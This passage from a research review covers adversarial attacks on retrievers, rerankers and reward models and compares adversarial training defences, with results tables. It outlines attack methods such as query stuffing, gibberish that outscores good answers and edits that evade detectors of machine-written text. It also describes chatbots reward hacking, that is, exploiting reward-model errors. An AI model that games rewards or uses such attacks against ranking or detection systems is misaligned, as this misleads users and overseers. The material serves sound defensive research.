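Training lowered this attacker's success rate to 46.1%, but the researchers did not train a detector without the restoring step, so the step's contribution is unknown. It could affect only part of the training data, because failed attacks enter training with all their edits in place. Updating the attacker during training clearly helped, since paraphrasing attacks succeeded 34% of the time against a detector trained on fixed examples and 3% against one trained with an evolving attacker. The label stays correct without the restoring step, because the detector only has to identify who wrote a text. In one successful attack, a "Scottish Parliamentary" commission became a "Grave Parliamentary" one, which is nonsense but still machine-written. The step mainly makes the threat more realistic, because someone passing off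 a chatbot's text as their own would want it to remain readable.

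## Search and reward models, where a valid attack is defined by ranking

Search engines and chatbot developers use language models that score texts instead of labelling them, then rank the texts by score. An attack on such a model is valid if it makes the model rank a worse text above a better one, whether or not the edited text still resembles the original. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) uses this definition to compare several kinds of adversarial training. Training on edits that were not designed to preserve meaning did little harm to ordinary performance and gave some protection against readable edits, but it did not reliably protect against attacks that insert whole sentences.

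### When an order is wrong

A retriever turns a query and millions of passages into vectors and scores each passage by its cosine similarity to the query. A reranker then processes the query together with each of the highest-scoring passages and scores those passages again. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers to a prompt, and developers train the chatbot to raise that score.

Write s(q, t) for the score that a model gives text t for query or prompt q, and g(q, t) for how good the text really is. An edited text x′ is a valid adversarial example against a better text c if

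s(q, x′) > s(q, c) although g(q, x′) < g(q, c)

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines success this way and uses people, language models or a stronger reward model to judge g.

An attack on a search model may change a passage's meaning as long as it doesn't make the passage better than the one it competes with. For example, the query might be "Is caffeine a narcotic?" and the best passage in the collection "Coffee contains caffeine, a stimulant". An attacker starts from the irrelevant passage "Nicotine is a stimulant, not a narcotic". Changing "Nicotine" to "Caffeine" alters one word, but the new passage answers the query and deserves to rank first, so the attack is invalid. Changing the whole passage to "narcotic caffeine is is narcotic" leaves almost nothing of the original, but the attack is valid because the new text doesn't answer the query,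 and a model that ranks it first has made an error.

This rule gives attackers a lot of freedom, because most edits to an irrelevant passage leave it irrelevant. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker whose gibberish outscored good answers under leading reward models, although random token strings scored poorly.

Earlier attacks on search models kept the similarity constraint from classification. *PRADA* (2022) looks for synonym swaps that raise a document's rank while keeping its similarity to the original at or above a minimum. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) counts it as an error if a document ranks higher or lower than it should. It trains the model to keep the same order after synonym swaps. This assumes that the swaps don't change a document's relevance,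 much as inheriting a label assumes that they don't change the correct label.

Preserving meaning can make an attack on a reward model invalid. Bukharin and colleagues used TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, on chatbot answers and compared each edited answer with its original. If the synonyms preserve the meaning, the two answers are equally good, and the reward model can rank either one higher without being wrong. According to human judges, TextFooler caused a wrong ranking in 13% to 20% of cases, depending on the reward model. An attacker trained without a similarity limit did so in 79% to 100%.

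Putting an answer in quotation marks keeps its meaning but arguably makes its style worse, so a lower score could be correct. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by making the same kind of change to both answers, so the better one should still score higher.

### The edits compared

Tamber and colleagues tested a small retriever, a reranker and a reward model with 3 billion parameters against four kinds of attack:

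- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- Gradient-guided swaps use the model's parameters to find tokens that raise the score, and usually produce nonsense.
- Readable swaps take their replacements from a masked language model, which predicts words that fit the context.
- Insertions add an unrelated sentence to a good text, or the query itself to an irrelevant passage.

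In the first three, the attacker edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, or a rejected answer until it outscores the preferred one. The search has no minimum similarity and can take 512 steps, scoring 256 texts at each, or about 131,000 in total. An inserted sentence succeeds if it raises the good text's score at all, since unrelated material shouldn't improve it. A passage with an inserted query has to rank first to count as a success.

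Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, had already found that nonsense can help an attacker. When they put three copies of the query at the start of a passage of random words, five retrievers ranked it first 23% to 48% of the time. With a coherent but irrelevant passage, the rates were 12% to 20%. The coherent passage may do worse because the rest of its text is clearly about something else.

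Validity is harder to judge when the swaps are readable, because they can change what the text means. In one example, the query was whether caffeine is a narcotic, and the attacker edited a passage about trees. After 128 readable swaps, the reranker ranked the passage first, but it now described people losing consciousness from coffee poisoning. This was closer to the subject, though it still didn't answer the query. In another example, the rejected answer gave instructions for producing racist abuse. The edited version still contained instructions but ended with a statement that such content is not allowed, which is part of what a good refusal would include.

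With enough steps, an attack like this could produce a text that is actually better. Nobody in the study rated the edited texts, and Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that some readable swaps may deserve a slightly higher score. A similarity limit could help by keeping the edited text close to the bad original, although the definition of a valid attack doesn't require one.

### Training that allows the meaning to change

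For simple edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, Tamber and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

w · max(0, s(q, x′) − s(q, x))²

The weight w sets the strength of the training. The penalty applies only if the edit raises the score. If an edit turns a relevant passage into nonsense, the score can fall without penalty, whereas an inherited label would still mark the passage as relevant. The penalty assumes only that the edit doesn't improve the text, which is fairly safe for a typo or an unrelated sentence.

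Models were also trained on shifted word vectors and on paraphrases. The paraphrase penalty applies to any difference in score, up or down, so it depends on the paraphrase keeping the original's meaning. A mixed version combined everything except paraphrases.

The table gives the average number of steps each attack needed, counting failures as 512 steps, and the success rate of sentence insertion. The task score measures ranking quality for rerankers and accuracy at picking the better answer for reward models, both out of 100. All results are for medium-strength training.

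| Model | Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Readable swaps | Sentence insertion, % | Task score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reranker | Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1 | 61.5 |
| Reranker | Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0 | 62.1 |
| Reranker | Gradient-guided swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8 | 61.5 |
| Reranker | Shifted vectors | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1 | 62.2 |
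| Reranker | Insertions | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2 | 61.9 |
| Reranker | Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 88 | 21.1 | 62.3 |
| Reranker | Mixed | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3 | 62.4 |
| Reward model | Ordinary | 98 | 94 | 49 | 2.33 | 63.3 |
| Reward model | Simple edits | 256 | 176 | 71 | 1.79 | 63.0 |
| Reward model | Gradient-guided swaps | 226 | 258 | 76 | 2.04 | 63.2 |
| Reward model | Shifted vectors | 148 | 123 | 66 | 1.99 | 63.3 |
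| Reward model | Insertions | 163 | 142 | 74 | 0.03 | 63.4 |
| Reward model | Paraphrases | 128 | 118 | 61 | 2.23 | 62.7 |
| Reward model | Mixed | 276 | 272 | 83 | 0.03 | 62.9 |

None of the training methods lowered the task score much. Mixed training raised it by 0.9 points for the reranker and 0.7 for the retriever, and lowered it by 0.4 for the reward model. Differences this small could be due to chance. Tamber and colleagues chose the medium strength for each single method based on performance on clean held-out data, so the table shows settings that suit clean data.

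### Readable and nonsensical examples

Training on simple edits or gradient-guided swaps also made reward models more resistant to readable swaps, though less so than to the attacks used in training. The model trained on simple edits withstood 2.6 times as many steps of simple edits as the ordinary model, but only 1.5 times as many steps of readable swaps. Part of the gap may come from readable swaps that improved the text, which a good model should reward.

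Training on paraphrases gave less protection against readable swaps than training on simple edits did, even though paraphrases are readable. Tamber and colleagues measured how consistently robustness rose with training strength, on a scale where 1 means it always rose. Against readable swaps, the figure was 0.53 to 0.68 for training on simple edits, depending on the model, and 0.00 to 0.20 for training on paraphrases.

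This doesn't show that nonsense is better training material than readable text. The paraphrases weren't chosen to fool the model, and their penalty was different. Each training edit also came from a single step, so the training texts were probably still mostly readable, unlike the gibberish a long attack produces. The study doesn't include the direct test, which would be to train a model on readable swaps.

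Wu and colleagues had better results with paraphrases. They trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores, then tested it on 28 kinds of hand-designed or automatic changes. On difficult chat questions, these changes lowered an ordinary model's accuracy by 16.6 points and the new model's by only 8.7, but the new model's accuracy on the unchanged questions was 4.2 points lower. The changes also weren't found by searching for edits that fooled the particular model, so paraphrase training may help with ordinary variation in wording but do little against an attacker who can try thousands of edits.

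### Insertions and mixed training

Protection against edits didn't carry over reliably to insertions. Training the reranker on simple edits left it slightly more vulnerable to inserted sentences, while training it on insertions cut the success rate of insertion attacks from 21.1% to 0.2%. Insertion training helped the reward model against all three kinds of edit but made the reranker slightly easier to attack with edits. Unlike the botnet and malware comparison, the study doesn't measure whether the attacks move a model's internal vectors in similar directions, so it doesn't test that explanation. *HARVE* (2026) also found that weaknesses can be specific, with eight reward models failing badly on particular kinds of manipulation.

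Mixed training came first in eight of nine comparisons at medium strength, across the three models and three kinds of edit. Its lead over the best single method was often tiny, such as 273 steps to 270. Still, each text in the mix received only one randomly chosen kind of edit or insertion, so the model was trained on fewer examples of each kind than a model trained on that kind alone.

Stronger training on a single kind of example could protect better against edits than the mix did. Training the reward model on gradient-guided swaps alone, with a weight 32 times as high, raised the averages to 403 steps for simple edits, 382 for gradient-guided swaps and 140 for readable ones, all well above the mixed model's figures. The task score was almost the same at 62.8. But inserted sentences succeeded 1.04% of the time, compared with 0.03% for the mix, so the clearest reason to mix examples is to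 cover both edits and insertions. The paper doesn't report these attack results for a mix trained with a higher weight.

Attacks usually succeeded even against the hardened models when given enough search. Readable swaps still succeeded against the mixed reward model 97% of the time within 512 steps. A smaller search would have made the defences look much better. When the search could score about 8,000 texts, strong training on simple edits appeared to cut the success rate of those edits against the retriever from 72% to 9%. When it could score 131,000 texts, the rate fell only from 99.7% to 78%.

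### Training chatbots with hardened reward models

A chatbot trained to raise its reward can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, a problem known as reward hacking. Tamber and colleagues trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with an ordinary reward model and with ones hardened by mixed training. A language model then compared the chatbots' answers to 1,774 prompts. It judged the answers from chatbots trained with hardened reward models better 46% to 47% of the time and worse 39% to 43% of the time, and the rest were ties. The advantage was statistically significant but small, at 0.07 to 0.10 points on a scale from −2 to 2.

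The chatbots trained with hardened reward models also drifted less from the original Llama. Less drift alone probably doesn't explain their better answers, because doubling the penalty for drift with the ordinary reward model shrank the chatbot's lead over the original Llama from 0.29 to 0.21. Better accuracy doesn't fully explain the result either, because the most strongly hardened reward model was only 0.2 points more accurate than the ordinary one. The experiment used only the mix of examples, so we can't tell which kind helped.

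Bukharin and colleagues got a similar benefit from adversarial answers written from scratch, which have no original to resemble. Their attacker learns to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and another reward model scores poorly, such as text without punctuation or with gibberish in the middle. They pair each with an ordinary answer and train the target model to prefer the ordinary one. A chatbot could then train for two to three times as many steps before its answers stopped being better than the original model's. The process took three times as much computing time as usual. About 1,000 adversarial examples worked best, and adding more made the chatbot worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike.
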